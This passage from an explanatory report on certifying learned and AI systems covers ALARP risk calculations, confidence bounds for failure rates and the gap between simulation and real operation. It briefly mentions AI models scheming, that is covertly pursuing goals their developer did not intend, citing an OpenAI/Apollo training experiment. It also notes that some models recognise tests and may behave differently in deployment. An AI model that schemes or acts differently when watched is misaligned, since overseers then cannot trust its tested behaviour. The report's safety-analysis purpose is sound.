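The company doesn't know that the rate is 10⁻⁷. Suppose it has tested the machines for 300,000 hours, with no people nearby, and seen nothing that would have killed someone. By the zero-failure rule, these tests support an upper bound of 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour at 95% confidence.

| | Rate known to be 10⁻⁷ | Evidence supports only a bound of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
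| Deaths a year | 0.2 | Up to 20 |
| Each worker's annual risk | 1 in 5,000 | Up to 1 in 50 |
| Region | Tolerable, if ALARP | Company can't rule out the intolerable region |
| Deaths prevented in ten years by halving the risk | 1 | Up to 100 |
| Value of preventing them | £1.34 million | Up to £134 million |
| Spending limit with a factor of 3 | £4 million | Up to £401 million |

The bound is 20 times the limit for workers. The true rate may be far lower, but the clean test is weak evidence of that. A fleet with a true rate of 10⁻⁶ would pass the same test about 74% of the time, and its workers would face an annual risk of 1 in 500, twice the limit.

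The cost calculation can't help, because halving the risk could be worth anything up to £134 million. The company also can't argue that safer machines would be too expensive, because HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a justification for an intolerable risk.

The company could add a separate safety function. If an independent emergency stop fails on at most one dangerous occasion in 20, the bound drops to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which brings each worker's risk down to the limit of 1 in 1,000. Alternatively, the company could support the same bound by testing alone for about 6 million failure-free hours, which would take 1,000 machines running day and night about eight months. Reaching the broadly acceptable region this way would take about 6 billion hours, which is not feasible.

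### Better evidence as a safety measure

Testing makes a machine safer only if someone acts on the results. HSE makes this point about inspections, which reduce uncertainty about whether a component will fail but don't themselves change the probability of failure. More evidence can therefore count as an ALARP measure only when it might change a decision, such as whether to fit a guard, repair a fault or withdraw the machines.

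Suppose that, after studying the design and the tests, engineers think there is a 98% chance that the fleet's rate is 10⁻⁷ and a 2% chance that it is 10⁻⁵. The expected number of deaths over ten years is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 200, or about 6. Guards for the whole fleet would cost £15 million and prevent all of these deaths.

- By an ordinary cost-benefit test, the company would not fit the guards, because preventing six deaths is worth only about £8 million. A perfect test of the true rate would change that decision if the rate were 10⁻⁵. It would reduce the expected deaths from about 6 to about 2 and would be worth about £5 million.
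- With a disproportion factor of 3, the company has to fit the guards now, because the spending limit is about £24 million. If a perfect test then showed that the rate was 10⁻⁷, the limit would drop to about £8 million and the guards would no longer be required. The test would probably save the company £15 million, but the expected number of deaths would rise from zero to about 2.

Better evidence can therefore save lives or money, depending on what the company would have done without it. The potential saving gives developers a useful incentive to gather evidence, because they have to pay for precautions until they can show that the precautions are unnecessary. But this reasoning depends on the 98%, which has to come from evidence about the design and how the developer built it.

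*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of calculation to a neural network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. Three of the five authors list HSE as an affiliation, but the paper is a research proposal, not HSE policy. It compares three ways to inspect a weld: using a human inspector, assumed to be perfect and costing £350 per image; using the network alone; and using the network but referring an image to the inspector whenever it predicts one of the two most serious defects.

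On 246 test images, the network found all 60 cases of one such defect, called lack of penetration, where the weld metal doesn't reach the full depth of the joint. But for welds with this defect, the expected cost was £4,502 per image for the network alone and £3,350 for the inspector. Most of the difference comes from mistakes the network never made in the test. After 60 successes, the Bayesian model still puts the chance that the network will pass the next such weld as sound at about 1 in 64, and the average cost of a failure is nearly £100,000. As with the fleet, though on a smaller scale, a short record without errors doesn't rule out expensive ones.

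Di Francesco and colleagues then calculated the value of knowing the network's true error rates. For 100 images of welds with lack of penetration, this was at most £5,107. For sound welds, it was about zero, because no plausible test result would change the choice of method. Developers should therefore spend money on tests that could change a decision, which are not always the tests that address their greatest uncertainty.

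The method's stopping rule is more lenient than British law, however. It treats the risk as ALARP once further verification costs more than it is worth, which amounts to a disproportion factor of 1. The method also expresses every consequence in money and sets no separate upper limit on the risk to a person. A company that used it for a machine that could kill someone would have to raise the disproportion factor and add such a limit.

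### Three other rules for residual risk

Railway engineers in France use a rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("at least as good overall"). A new system must be at least as safe as the existing systems that do the same job, though it may be worse in one respect if it is better in others. Engineers can apply the rule without agreeing on a price for a life, and it is easy for the public to understand. But it requires a comparable system with a known safety record, and it allows a new machine to be as dangerous as a bad old one even if a cheap change would make it much safer. Road-vehicle regulators make a similar comparison with human drivers, which a later section describes.

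Minimum endogenous mortality, a rule from Germany, starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children from about 5 to 15. That rate is traditionally taken as 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. Because people depend on many technical systems, a new one may add at most a twentieth of this, or 10⁻⁵. The baseline is lower today, and HSE's UK figures for 1999 were already about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for boys aged 5 to 14 and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for girls.

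European machinery law has no general numerical limit on the risk of death. The manufacturer must first remove hazards through design, then add protection against those that remain, and then warn users about the residual risk. The law takes account of what is technically and economically possible, but it contains no gross-disproportion test. The European Commission argued before the EU's Court of Justice that the British phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" gave workers less protection than EU law required. The court dismissed the case in 2007.

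The rules give different answers for the fleet:

| Rule | If the rate is known to be 10⁻⁷ | If the evidence supports only 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP | Tolerable, once further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth | Not shown to be tolerable |
| GAMAB | Passes if existing machines cause at least 0.2 deaths a year in the same work | Passes only if existing machines cause at least 20 |
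| Minimum endogenous mortality | Fails, because each worker's risk is 20 times the limit | Not shown to pass, because the bound is 2,000 times the limit |
| EU machinery law | Depends on the design and protective measures | The same, although weak evidence makes it harder to show that the measures work |

All three alternatives still require evidence. GAMAB may require more, because the engineer has to estimate the failure rates of two systems.

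### Unknown probabilities and shared failures

Critics of ALARP object that it multiplies a cost by a probability nobody knows. In an example from HSE's checklist, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, and an analysis puts its frequency at 1 in 100,000 per year. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life would be worth only £9,283. Even if the company had to spend up to 10 times the benefit, its limit would be about £93,000. If the true frequency were 100 times higher, the limit would be £9.3 million, and the analyst's mistake would have excused the company from spending more than £93,000.

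HSE partly addresses this uncertainty by expecting companies to vary their assumptions and see whether the conclusion changes. If an input could be wrong by a factor of 3, a measure whose ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that has not clearly been ruled out. When the probability is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that the accident will happen and concentrates on its consequences. This is sensible, but it replaces the calculation with a judgement about precautions. A certifier is left to make the same kind of judgement when nobody can connect a probabilistic reachability claim to real operation.

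Learned controllers also carry a danger that average risk figures don't show. The 1,000 machines run the same software, so a faulty update or an unusual lighting condition could affect many at once. If all of the fleet's 0.2 deaths a year came from accidents that each killed 50 people, such an accident would occur once in 250 years on average, and each worker's risk would still be 1 in 5,000.

HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people. It regards the risk of such an accident as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year, and the fleet's frequency would be 20 times that limit. HSE based the figure on the risk that ministers judged just tolerable for the industrial installations at Canvey Island, and warns that it may not be valid for very different hazards. Applying it to machines spread over many sites is only an analogy. Still, the fleet's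 developer should have to report how many machines could fail together as well as how often one fails.

### Who bears the risk, and who counts the cost

A company can lower each worker's risk without making anyone safer overall. At the upper bound of 10⁻⁵, a worker who is the only operator of a machine faces a risk of 1 in 50. If 20 workers take turns at each machine, each worker's risk falls to 1 in 1,000, exactly at the limit, but the fleet still kills up to 20 people a year. HSE anticipated this and assesses the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, so a company can't pass simply by replacing its workers often.

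The limit on tolerable risk is also ten times higher for workers than for the public, and people outside the company may be exposed without benefiting. HSE counts reductions in risk to the public as benefits, even if the company gains nothing from them. But somebody still has to decide whether the activity is worth the risk, and applying a disproportion factor doesn't determine whether the people who bear that risk have been treated fairly.

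The company usually estimates the cost of its own safety measures, and it has a reason to estimate high. HSE's inspectors look for several ways of inflating the figure. A company can't use the price of a luxury version when a standard one would work, and it has to subtract any savings that the measure brings. It can't argue that it is unable to afford the measure. If it includes lost production in the cost, it should show that the work could not be done during planned maintenance.

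These checks can change whether a company has to fit a safety measure. Suppose the company says the fleet's new emergency stop would cost £5 million, above the £4 million spending limit. If £1.5 million of this is for a shutdown that could coincide with routine maintenance, the real cost is £3.5 million and the company has to fit the stop. An inspector can find that error without knowing anything about neural networks. A developer's claim that retraining a network would take a year is harder to check, because few outsiders have the data or expertise to challenge it.

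Developers can also misuse ALARP to excuse missing proof. Even if verifying a large network is impracticable, the unverified network is not necessarily as safe as is reasonably practicable, because the developer may still be able to add a simpler safety function, restrict where the machine works or keep people away from it. If none of these measures brings the risk below the upper limit, the company should not run the machine.

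The limit is easier to evade than this suggests, because a developer with no credible failure rate can't place the system in any region, and HSE tells people to interpret the boundaries with common sense. HSE wrote the framework to explain its own decisions, not to guide companies, though industry uses it widely. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises the resulting targets. A certifier can make the limit harder to evade by treating an unknown rate as a failure to meet it, which is consistent with the burden of proof in *Edwards*.

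### ALARP for frontier AI

Some researchers want to extend ALARP to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI developers' safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They argue that in established industries it covers the system's whole life, including the decisions that made the system safer before anyone tested it.

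One example is a model that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer can't remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because some requests still get through, it adds training that teaches the model to reason about its safety rules before answering. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

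The example gives a clear order of work but no probabilities or costs, so it can't show that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Feakins and colleagues also cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which similar training reduced a model's rate of scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) from over 10% to under 1%. That reduction is large, but ALARP would also require the developer to say how much harm the remaining scheming could do and what it would cost to reduce it further.

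*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that developers instead show that the likelihood of a catastrophe is below an acceptable threshold. Unlike ALARP, this test doesn't require a developer to keep looking for reasonably practicable improvements once it has met the threshold. HSE's framework requires both tests, and AI developers could combine them too.

Frontier AI lacks two parts of the British system. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the field does not have the established standards that engineers in other industries use to derive their safety requirements, so there is little good practice to start from. The developer is also usually the risk owner, and there is no equivalent of HSE to challenge its figures. HSE is still developing its approach to AI at work and is working with standards bodies on how AI should interact with machinery.

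The largest difficulty is the size of the possible loss. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in a conventional risk assessment would appear to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a risk owner may deploy a system once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss, so the calculation would require the developer to spend without limit. Assigning the loss a very large finite value gives almost the same answer, and the result then depends on a probability nobody can measure.

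The upper limit on risk handles an AI catastrophe better than the cost comparison does. In 2001, HSE wrote that society regards some risks as unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. If a government put an AI catastrophe in that category, a developer could not justify the risk by showing how much it had spent on reducing it.

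## What the two numbers in a statistical guarantee mean, and how they are misread

People have to agree on what a failure-rate claim means before they can compare the rate with an acceptance criterion or use it in an ALARP calculation. A bound obtained by sampling comes with two percentages, both usually close to 100, that are easy to confuse.

### A drone flying along a wall

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines simulations, proofs and assumptions into one safety case. One example is a simulated drone that flies along a wall in the wind. It must never come within 1 metre of the wall or the floor, and whenever it is far from either surface it must move closer. The drone gets its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors. Vin and colleagues modelled both sources by taking the drone's true position from the simulator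 and adding typical errors.

In 53% of the simulated scenes, satellite reception was good and the wind was within set limits. For these scenes, a proof shows that the drone meets its requirements if its sensors and flight controls perform as specified. For the other 47%, the drone passed all 1,738 simulated flights, which took eight hours to run. The reported result is at least 99.60% correctness at 99.9% confidence.

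The zero-failure rule gives the same result. We need the success rate p at which 1,738 clean flights in a row have a chance of only 0.1%:

p¹⁷³⁸ = 0.001, so p = 0.001^(1/1738) ≈ 0.9960

The 1,738 clean flights bound the violation probability ε at 0.40%, with β = 0.1%. This means that if the drone broke a requirement in 0.40% or more of such flights, at most one in 1,000 test campaigns would produce 1,738 clean flights.

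The figure for the drone is higher, at 99.81%. To get it, the tool counts 3,718 scenes as passed, although 1,980 of them were never simulated and count only because of the proof and its assumptions. When Vin and colleagues spent the same eight hours testing the whole drone without the proof, they got 1,752 clean flights and a bound of 99.61%. The improvement depends on the sensors and controls performing as assumed, and the 99.9% confidence does not account for the chance that they don't. If an assessor puts that chance at even 1%, it is ten times as large as β.

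### "The drone is 99.9% safe"

This reading mistakes the confidence for the success rate. Ten flights without a failure would also have supported 99.9% confidence, but only in the claim that the drone succeeds at least 50% of the time. The confidence describes how often the test method gives a true lower bound on the success rate, and that bound can be low.

"99.6% safe" uses the right number but claims more than the guarantee supports. The 99.6% is a lower limit, so the true success rate may be higher. It also counts flights in which the drone met all its requirements, and a drone that approaches the wall too slowly fails a requirement without endangering anyone. Vin and colleagues state that their guarantee applies to the simulated system, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

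### "There is a 99.9% chance that this drone meets the bound"

The drone's violation probability is a fixed number that either is or isn't below 0.40%. The 99.9% describes how reliable the method is over many repeated test campaigns, so it is a mistake to read it as the probability that this particular drone is below 0.40%. This mistake is more tempting because it uses both numbers in the right places. Calculating a probability for this drone would require an assumption about how likely good and bad drones were before the test.

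Suppose a certifier tests 10,000 designs this way. Of these, 9,900 violate a requirement in 0.4% of flights, just over the bound, and the other 100 do so in 0.1%. About 9 of the 9,900 and about 18 of the 100 will complete 1,738 flights without a violation. All of these get the same certificate, marked "99.9% confidence", but about a third of them don't meet the bound. If half of the 10,000 designs had the 0.1% violation rate, more than 99% of those that passed would meet the bound.

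A developer can produce something like the first mixture by training thousands of variants of a network and submitting whichever one passes. A milder version of the same problem occurs when a developer repeats the campaign after each repair and reports only the clean one. Ten attempts then raise the chance of a lucky pass from 0.1% to as much as 1%.

Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, denied that the confidence level was the probability that a particular interval contained the true value. *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) shows why the distinction matters. In its example, a sample of ten people gives a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.4 for an average. A reliable source then reveals how much people really vary, which shows that this sample was unusually spread out. Among samples as spread out as this one, 99.8%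 of the intervals contain the true average. The same interval now has two percentages, and the method gives no reason to prefer either.

If an engineer finds a wiring fault in a drone that passed every test, the engineer should no longer be 99.9% sure that the bound holds for that drone, even though the method still produces true bounds 99.9% of the time.

### Swapping, multiplying and trading the numbers

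Accidentally swapping the numbers makes the system look more reliable than the tests showed. The result becomes 99.9% correctness at 99.6% confidence, a much stronger claim that would take about 5,500 clean flights to support instead of 1,738.

Other people multiply the two numbers and call the drone "99.5% safe", since 0.996 × 0.999 ≈ 0.995. But the lower limit on the drone's success rate is 99.6%, not 99.5%. The product has a different meaning, explained below with the combined bound.

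Claims about separate parts of a system can be validly combined. In another of Vin and colleagues' examples, a car has to brake before it gets too close to the vehicle ahead. They tested the perception system and found it at least 95.59% correct, and they assumed at least 99% for the brakes, both at 99.9% confidence. The car can fail only if at least one part fails, so its failure probability is at most 4.41% + 1% = 5.41%, which leaves at least 94.59% correctness for the whole car. This result relies on both bounds being true. If the evidence for each is independent, the confidence that both are true is 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.8%. With 50 such parts, it would fall to about 95%.

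A very small β can also make a weak result look strong. The same 1,738 clean flights support all of these claims:

| Confidence | Bound on violations per flight | Violations expected in 1,000 flights at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| 95% | 0.17% | 1.7 |
| 99.9% | 0.40% | 4 |
| 99.9999% | 0.79% | 8 |
| All but 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.1% | 21 |

Every row contains the same amount of evidence. The last row uses the confidence level that Lin and Bansal chose for their three vehicles. At that level, the engineer is almost certain only that the drone breaks a requirement in no more than one flight in 48. If that rate is unacceptable, a smaller β doesn't help. A certifier should fix the confidence level before the test, so that the developer can't choose the most attractive row afterwards.

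### From one flight to an hour or a fleet

The 0.40% applies to one flight. If the drone's violation probability is exactly at the bound, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent flights is

1 − (1 − 0.00397)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

A fleet of 100 drones that each make ten flights a day would reach 1,000 flights in a day. The claim only sets an upper limit on the violation probability, so the true probability may be lower. If it were 0.01% per flight, the chance of at least one violation over those 1,000 flights would be about 10%.

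A rate per hour depends on how long each flight lasts. If each flight took a minute, an hour of flying would contain 60 flights, and the chance of at least one violation in that hour would be about 21% at the bound. If flights share conditions, such as a storm that affects the whole fleet, violations will cluster. The chance of at least one violation in 1,000 flights is then lower than 98%, but the average is still four.

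The confidence, by contrast, concerns a risk that buying more drones doesn't average out. If the test campaign was lucky and the true rate is above 0.40%, it is above 0.40% for every drone that runs the same software.

### Averages that hide a bad campaign or a bad place

Basic split conformal prediction guarantees coverage, the share of future flights for which a claim holds, only on average over the campaigns that the engineers might have run. Suppose they hadn't chosen the 1-metre limit in advance, but had instead found the flight that came closest to the wall and claimed that the drone always stays at least that far away. The coverage of this claim would vary from campaign to campaign.

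For independent runs without ties, it follows the beta distribution mentioned earlier. If the engineer scores n runs and sets the cut-off at the k-th smallest score, the distribution is

Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with an average of k / (n + 1)

Here a higher score means a closer approach to the wall, and the cut-off is the highest of 1,738 scores, so the statistical coverage follows a Beta(1738, 1) distribution. Its average is 1738/1739, or 99.94%. The chance that the coverage is below c is c¹⁷³⁸, which is 0.1% when c is 99.60%. The engineers can therefore claim average coverage of 99.94%, or coverage of at least 99.60% with 99.9% confidence.

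A claim with a stated confidence is more useful than an average over possible campaigns, even though the average looks better. A certifier usually has one campaign to look at, and if it was unlucky, good results in campaigns that nobody ran don't make the product safer. The claim with a stated confidence limits how often such an unlucky campaign can occur.

Neither claim covers each situation separately. The drone's bound on violations is 0.19% over all scenes but 0.40% over those with poor reception or strong wind, and the second figure is the relevant one for an operator who flies only on windy days. Even that bound could hold despite a violation rate of 40% in a condition that affects one in 100 of those scenes, just as an autoland system could meet an average limit despite a high risk at an extreme centre of gravity.

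The engineers could test each kind of scene separately. To support the 0.40% bound in 20 kinds of scene, with 99.9% confidence that all 20 bounds are true, they would need about 2,490 clean flights of each kind, or about 50,000 in total. They would also have to know which 20 kinds matter. Sampling can't provide a bound for every individual situation, because most exact combinations of wind, position and sensor error will never appear in a test. A bound for every starting state, like the one Katz and colleagues calculated for collision avoidance, needs a model of what happens between the tested points.

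### Combining the two numbers

A certifier may want a single probability that the next run will fail. Suppose the engineers fix ε and β in advance and then use the test runs to choose the claimed set, as they did with the distance from the wall. Before they run the campaign, there are two ways the next run could fail.

1. With probability at least 1 − β, the campaign produces a set whose violation probability is at most ε. The next run then leaves it with probability at most ε.
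2. With probability at most β, the campaign is unlucky and the set is worse than that. In the worst case, the next run is certain to leave it.
3. The total is at most (1 − β) × ε + β × 1 = ε + β − εβ.

With the drone's numbers, this is 0.40% + 0.10%, or about 0.50%. The people who multiplied the two numbers had calculated the same quantity, since 1 − (0.996 × 0.999) is also about 0.50%.

The bound is conservative. For the distance from the wall, the true average is 1/1739, or 0.06%, because even an unlucky campaign usually produces a set only slightly worse than the guaranteed level. The derivation doesn't apply directly to a drone whose requirements were fixed before the test. That drone's violation probability doesn't depend on the campaign, and a bad drone might still produce a clean campaign. To combine the two numbers in this case, an assessor needs a degree of belief about the drone.

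Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, start from an assessor's belief, held with doubt x, that a system's probability of failure on demand is below y. They know nothing else about the assessor's opinion, so they assume the worst case, in which the failure probability is y if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The overall probability of failure on demand is then x + y − xy, the same formula with a different meaning. The assessor's doubt can include errors in the simulator or the argument, while β covers only random variation in the sample. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, much of the uncertainty about such claims comes from lack of knowledge, so expert judgement will probably always be part of the assessment.

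The formula requires near-certainty. Suppose a system may fail on at most one demand in 1,000. An assessor who believes it is ten times better must be 99.91% sure of that, because the 0.09% doubt and the claimed 0.01% failure probability add up to the 0.1% limit. For a limit of 10⁻⁵, the assessor would have to be more than 99.999% sure. Bloomfield and colleagues think experts are unlikely to express such confidence, and that others wouldn't believe them if they did.

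Combining ε and β into one bound stops being a practical way to justify a claim when the target is 10⁻⁹. With β at 0.1%, the combined bound can't fall below 0.1%, which is a million times the target, even if ε is zero. Splitting the 10⁻⁹ equally between ε and β would take about 43 billion clean runs, compared with 3 billion for a bound of 10⁻⁹ at the usual 95% confidence. At the pace of the drone simulations, 43 billion runs would take more than 20,000 years.

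Doubt would have less effect if the assessor could show that the true failure probability is at most 100 times the claimed one. A doubt of 0.1% would then raise the combined figure by only about 10%. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this kind of argument but consider it harder to defend. The difficulty depends on the source of the doubt. A long campaign without failures makes frequent failures in the tested conditions very unlikely, so the assessor can limit how much bad luck in sampling matters. But a wrong model of the camera or the wind could make the system fail far more often than any simulation suggests, and running the same simulator for longer can't put a limit on that error.

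The doubt can account for most of the average failure probability even at modest targets. Bloomfield and colleagues gave 12 safety experts a description of a safety function and asked them to judge its probability of failure. Three gave very high figures. The group was about 90% confident that the function would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, yet the average failure probability implied by its judgements was about 1 in 100, because the small chance of a much worse system pulled the average up.

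As an informal remedy, assessors already claim a level of safety one step below the one they think most likely. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that standards should treat confidence more explicitly. They found that IEC 61508 required more than 70% confidence in hardware failure data but set no explicit level for a safety function as a whole. Two of them had taken part in a study of computers in the British nuclear industry that recommended a companion to ALARP called ACARP, under which the assessor must be "as confident as reasonably practicable". Regulators had not adopted ACARP by 2007.

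### How trained people read confidence

There is good evidence that people with scientific training misread confidence intervals, though it comes mostly from other fields. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, questioned 120 researchers, 34 master's students and 442 first-year students in psychology. Participants read that a professor had calculated a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 for an average. They then marked six false statements about the interval as true or false.

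The researchers accepted an average of 3.45 of the six false statements, and the first-year students, who had never studied the subject, accepted 3.51. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six. Hoekstra and colleagues found that 59% of the researchers accepted that the true average had a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4, which is the same mistake as giving this drone a 99.9% chance of meeting its bound. Researchers who rated their own statistical experience more highly did no better.

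These results may exaggerate how many people hold a particular false belief. The questionnaire had no "don't know" option, and someone who guesses at random will accept three of the six statements on average. *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students’ Intuitions When Interpreting CIs* reports that Miller and Ulrich objected that some of the statements could be read as correct, and that a later replication added two correct statements. In that replication, master's students were more likely to accept the correct statements than the false ones, while first-year students were about as likely to accept either.

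Morey and colleagues replied that the answers were no evidence that participants had the correct readings in mind. They also argued that those readings only repeat the definition of a confidence interval and give no information about where the true value lies. The second point matters more to a certifier. In the example of the 10,000 designs, the statement "Our method gives true bounds 99.9% of the time" was correct even though a third of the approved designs were too dangerous.

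The problem extends beyond one questionnaire. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread misunderstandings in every group. Participants made fewer mistakes of some kinds with confidence intervals than with p-values, another common way to report a statistical result, but error rates remained high.

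None of these studies measures how often safety engineers or certifiers make these mistakes. Hoekstra and colleagues studied psychologists. Lytsy and colleagues summarise their participants as students, researchers, clinicians, statisticians and teachers of research methods, and don't mention safety engineers. The 12 experts in Bloomfield and colleagues' experiment worked on safety, but they estimated a failure probability rather than interpreting someone else's interval. The psychologists made these mistakes even though they used confidence intervals in their work. Engineers may do better because they use these numbers in theirs, but a certifier would be unwise to assume so.

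### A wording for the certificate

The simplest precaution is to write the claim so that readers don't have to interpret the word "confidence". The certificate should give the number of runs and failures, what counted as a failure, and where the runs came from. It should also express the bound as expected failures over a realistic amount of use, and confirm that the developer fixed the number of runs in advance, as Vin and colleagues' tool does. A developer who can stop whenever the results look good is more likely to get a good result by chance.

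The statistical statement should be only one part of the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assess confidence in four ways, of which probability is one. The others are whether the argument is logically sound, whether it survives challenge, and what risks remain. For a drone with the results above, the statistical part could read:

We ran 1,738 simulated flights, drawn at random from the scenes in Annex A with poor satellite reception or wind above the rated limits. The drone met all its clearance and progress requirements in every flight. If it violated a requirement in 0.4% or more of such flights, fewer than one in 1,000 campaigns of this size would show no violations. The one-in-1,000 figure is not the probability that the drone is safe, or that its true violation rate is below 0.4%. At a rate of 0.4%, the operator should expect about four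 violations in every 1,000 flights. The rate is an average over the scenes in Annex A and may be higher in some of them. It does not apply to other conditions or to later versions of the software. Annex B gives the separate evidence that the simulator matches real flights. We fixed the software, the requirements and the number of flights before testing. Annex C lists every earlier campaign on this design, including those that failed.

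## Whether the tested situations match real operation

The evidence that the simulator matches real flights appears only in an annex to the drone's certificate. Without that evidence, the 0.4% bound applies only to simulated flights.

### Independence, exchangeability and feedback

The zero-failure rule multiplies together one factor of (1 − ε) for each run. This is valid only if the runs are independent, meaning the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for another. Conformal prediction needs a weaker property, exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the test runs and the new run is equally likely. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, because an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025), which applies conformal prediction to control problems, describes exchangeability as the method's core assumption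 and warns that real-world shifts can violate it.

Pictures within a closed-loop run are not interchangeable samples, because the picture TaxiNet receives depends on how it steered a moment earlier. Engineers can avoid this problem by treating each whole run as one sample, with a fresh starting state and fresh disturbances. The problem returns if they measure errors picture by picture, using data that another controller collected.

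Suppose the network makes a dangerous error on 0.1% of pictures taken near the centreline and 5% of those taken far from it. If a human pilot collects the test pictures and stays near the centreline 99% of the time, the network's error rate in testing will be about 0.15%. If the network's own steering keeps the aircraft there only 80% of the time, its error rate in use will be about 1.1%, roughly seven times higher, even on the same runway and in the same weather. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) describes the same effect in a planner that relies on a trajectory predictor. The planner's decisions determine which states the predictor encounters, and these differ from the states in the recorded data.

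Errors can also share a cause. Suppose each picture has a 1% chance of a bad error. If the errors are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 10⁻²⁰. But if low sun causes them all and lasts for several seconds, the probability could be close to 1%.

Failures in separate runs can also share a cause. Suppose engineers make 30 runs on each of ten days and see no failures. If they treated the 300 runs as independent, they would bound the violation probability at 1%. But if low sun makes every run fail on one day in 20, the true probability is 5%, and the engineers had a 60% chance of picking ten days without it. They had only ten independent samples of the light, which support a bound of about 26%.

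### Two bounds on the cost of a mismatch

The total variation distance d between test and service conditions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Leaving the safe set is an event, so if ε is a true bound in the tests,

P(violation in service) ≤ ε + d

With ε = 0.1% and d = 1%, the bound is 1.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the mismatch, d. More testing can reduce only ε. The bound allows for the case where 1% of service situations never occurred in testing and the system fails in all of them. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a mismatch adds the same amount to the error bound of conformal guarantees, whether they hold on average or with a stated confidence.

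The other bound uses a ratio. If no situation is more than ρ times as common in service as in tests, then

P(violation in service) = Σ q(s) × f(s) ≤ Σ ρ × p(s) × f(s) ≤ ρε

Here p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities of situation s in tests and in service, and f(s) is the chance of a violation in that situation. Suppose fog is present in 1% of test runs and 5% of service runs, and nothing else differs. Then d is 4% and ρ is 5. With ε = 0.1%, the first bound gives 4.1% and the second gives 0.5%. The engineers can use the lower figure, and about 15,000 test runs without a violation would reduce it to 0.1% by lowering ε to 0.02%.

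They can also limit ρ by designing the test campaign to do so. If they test 20 conditions equally often, ρ can't exceed 20 for any mix of those conditions, as long as the runs within each condition are representative. But if service includes a situation that the tests cannot produce, ρ is infinite and only the first bound still applies.

Both bounds depend on how engineers define a situation. If every distinct picture counts as a situation, d is close to 1 and the bounds are useless, because hardly any simulated picture matches a real one pixel for pixel. Engineers have to use a coarser description, such as light, wind and position, and argue that nothing else affects the chance of failure. That argument would have been wrong for TaxiNet, which was led off the runway by a painted marking that such a description omits.

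### Evidence for d and ρ

Weather records, traffic counts and logs from human-operated vehicles show how often the listed conditions occur. Engineers can collect this evidence without observing a failure. If 2,995 randomly chosen service runs all stay within the tested conditions, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of runs involve untested conditions. However, logs from human drivers don't show which states the vehicle will reach under the new controller.

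Only the system's own operating record can show whether the tested situations match real operation, and most of that record arrives after approval. Under the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, manufacturers must report every year on safety-relevant events. They must also show that performance on the road is consistent with what was assessed before the vehicle went on sale, and report any operation outside the approved domain. A monitor that flags out-of-distribution inputs, like the one in the Daedalean studies described in the next section, can help count unfamiliar situations. Some AI models can recognise tests, as a later section describes, so they may behave differently in operation even when the listed conditions are the same as in testing.

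### How certifiers judge a simulator

Before approval, a certifier has to judge the simulator itself. The EU rules don't allow approval to rest on simulation alone, and the authority must conduct or witness physical tests. For the simulations to count as evidence, the manufacturer has to:

1. Verify the software by looking for coding faults, estimating numerical errors and finding the parameters that affect the results most.
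2. Validate the model against physical data, using measures such as detection rates, positions over time and the moment when braking starts.
3. Estimate the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, and calculate its effect on the results.
4. Add safety margins that reflect that uncertainty.

The authority reviews this credibility assessment and may run its own physical tests. The outcome defines the limits within which the simulator can support approval.

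Margins work well for quantities such as stopping distance. If simulated stops differ from track measurements by up to 0.3 metres, the manufacturer can count any simulated stop within 0.3 metres of a pedestrian as a collision. A camera model has no equally simple margin, because the car may fail to detect the pedestrian at all.

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer sets the threshold for how closely the simulator must match reality and has to justify it for the purpose of the test. A single threshold would hardly suit every kind of simulator, but without one, a manufacturer can validate a simulator without bounding d.

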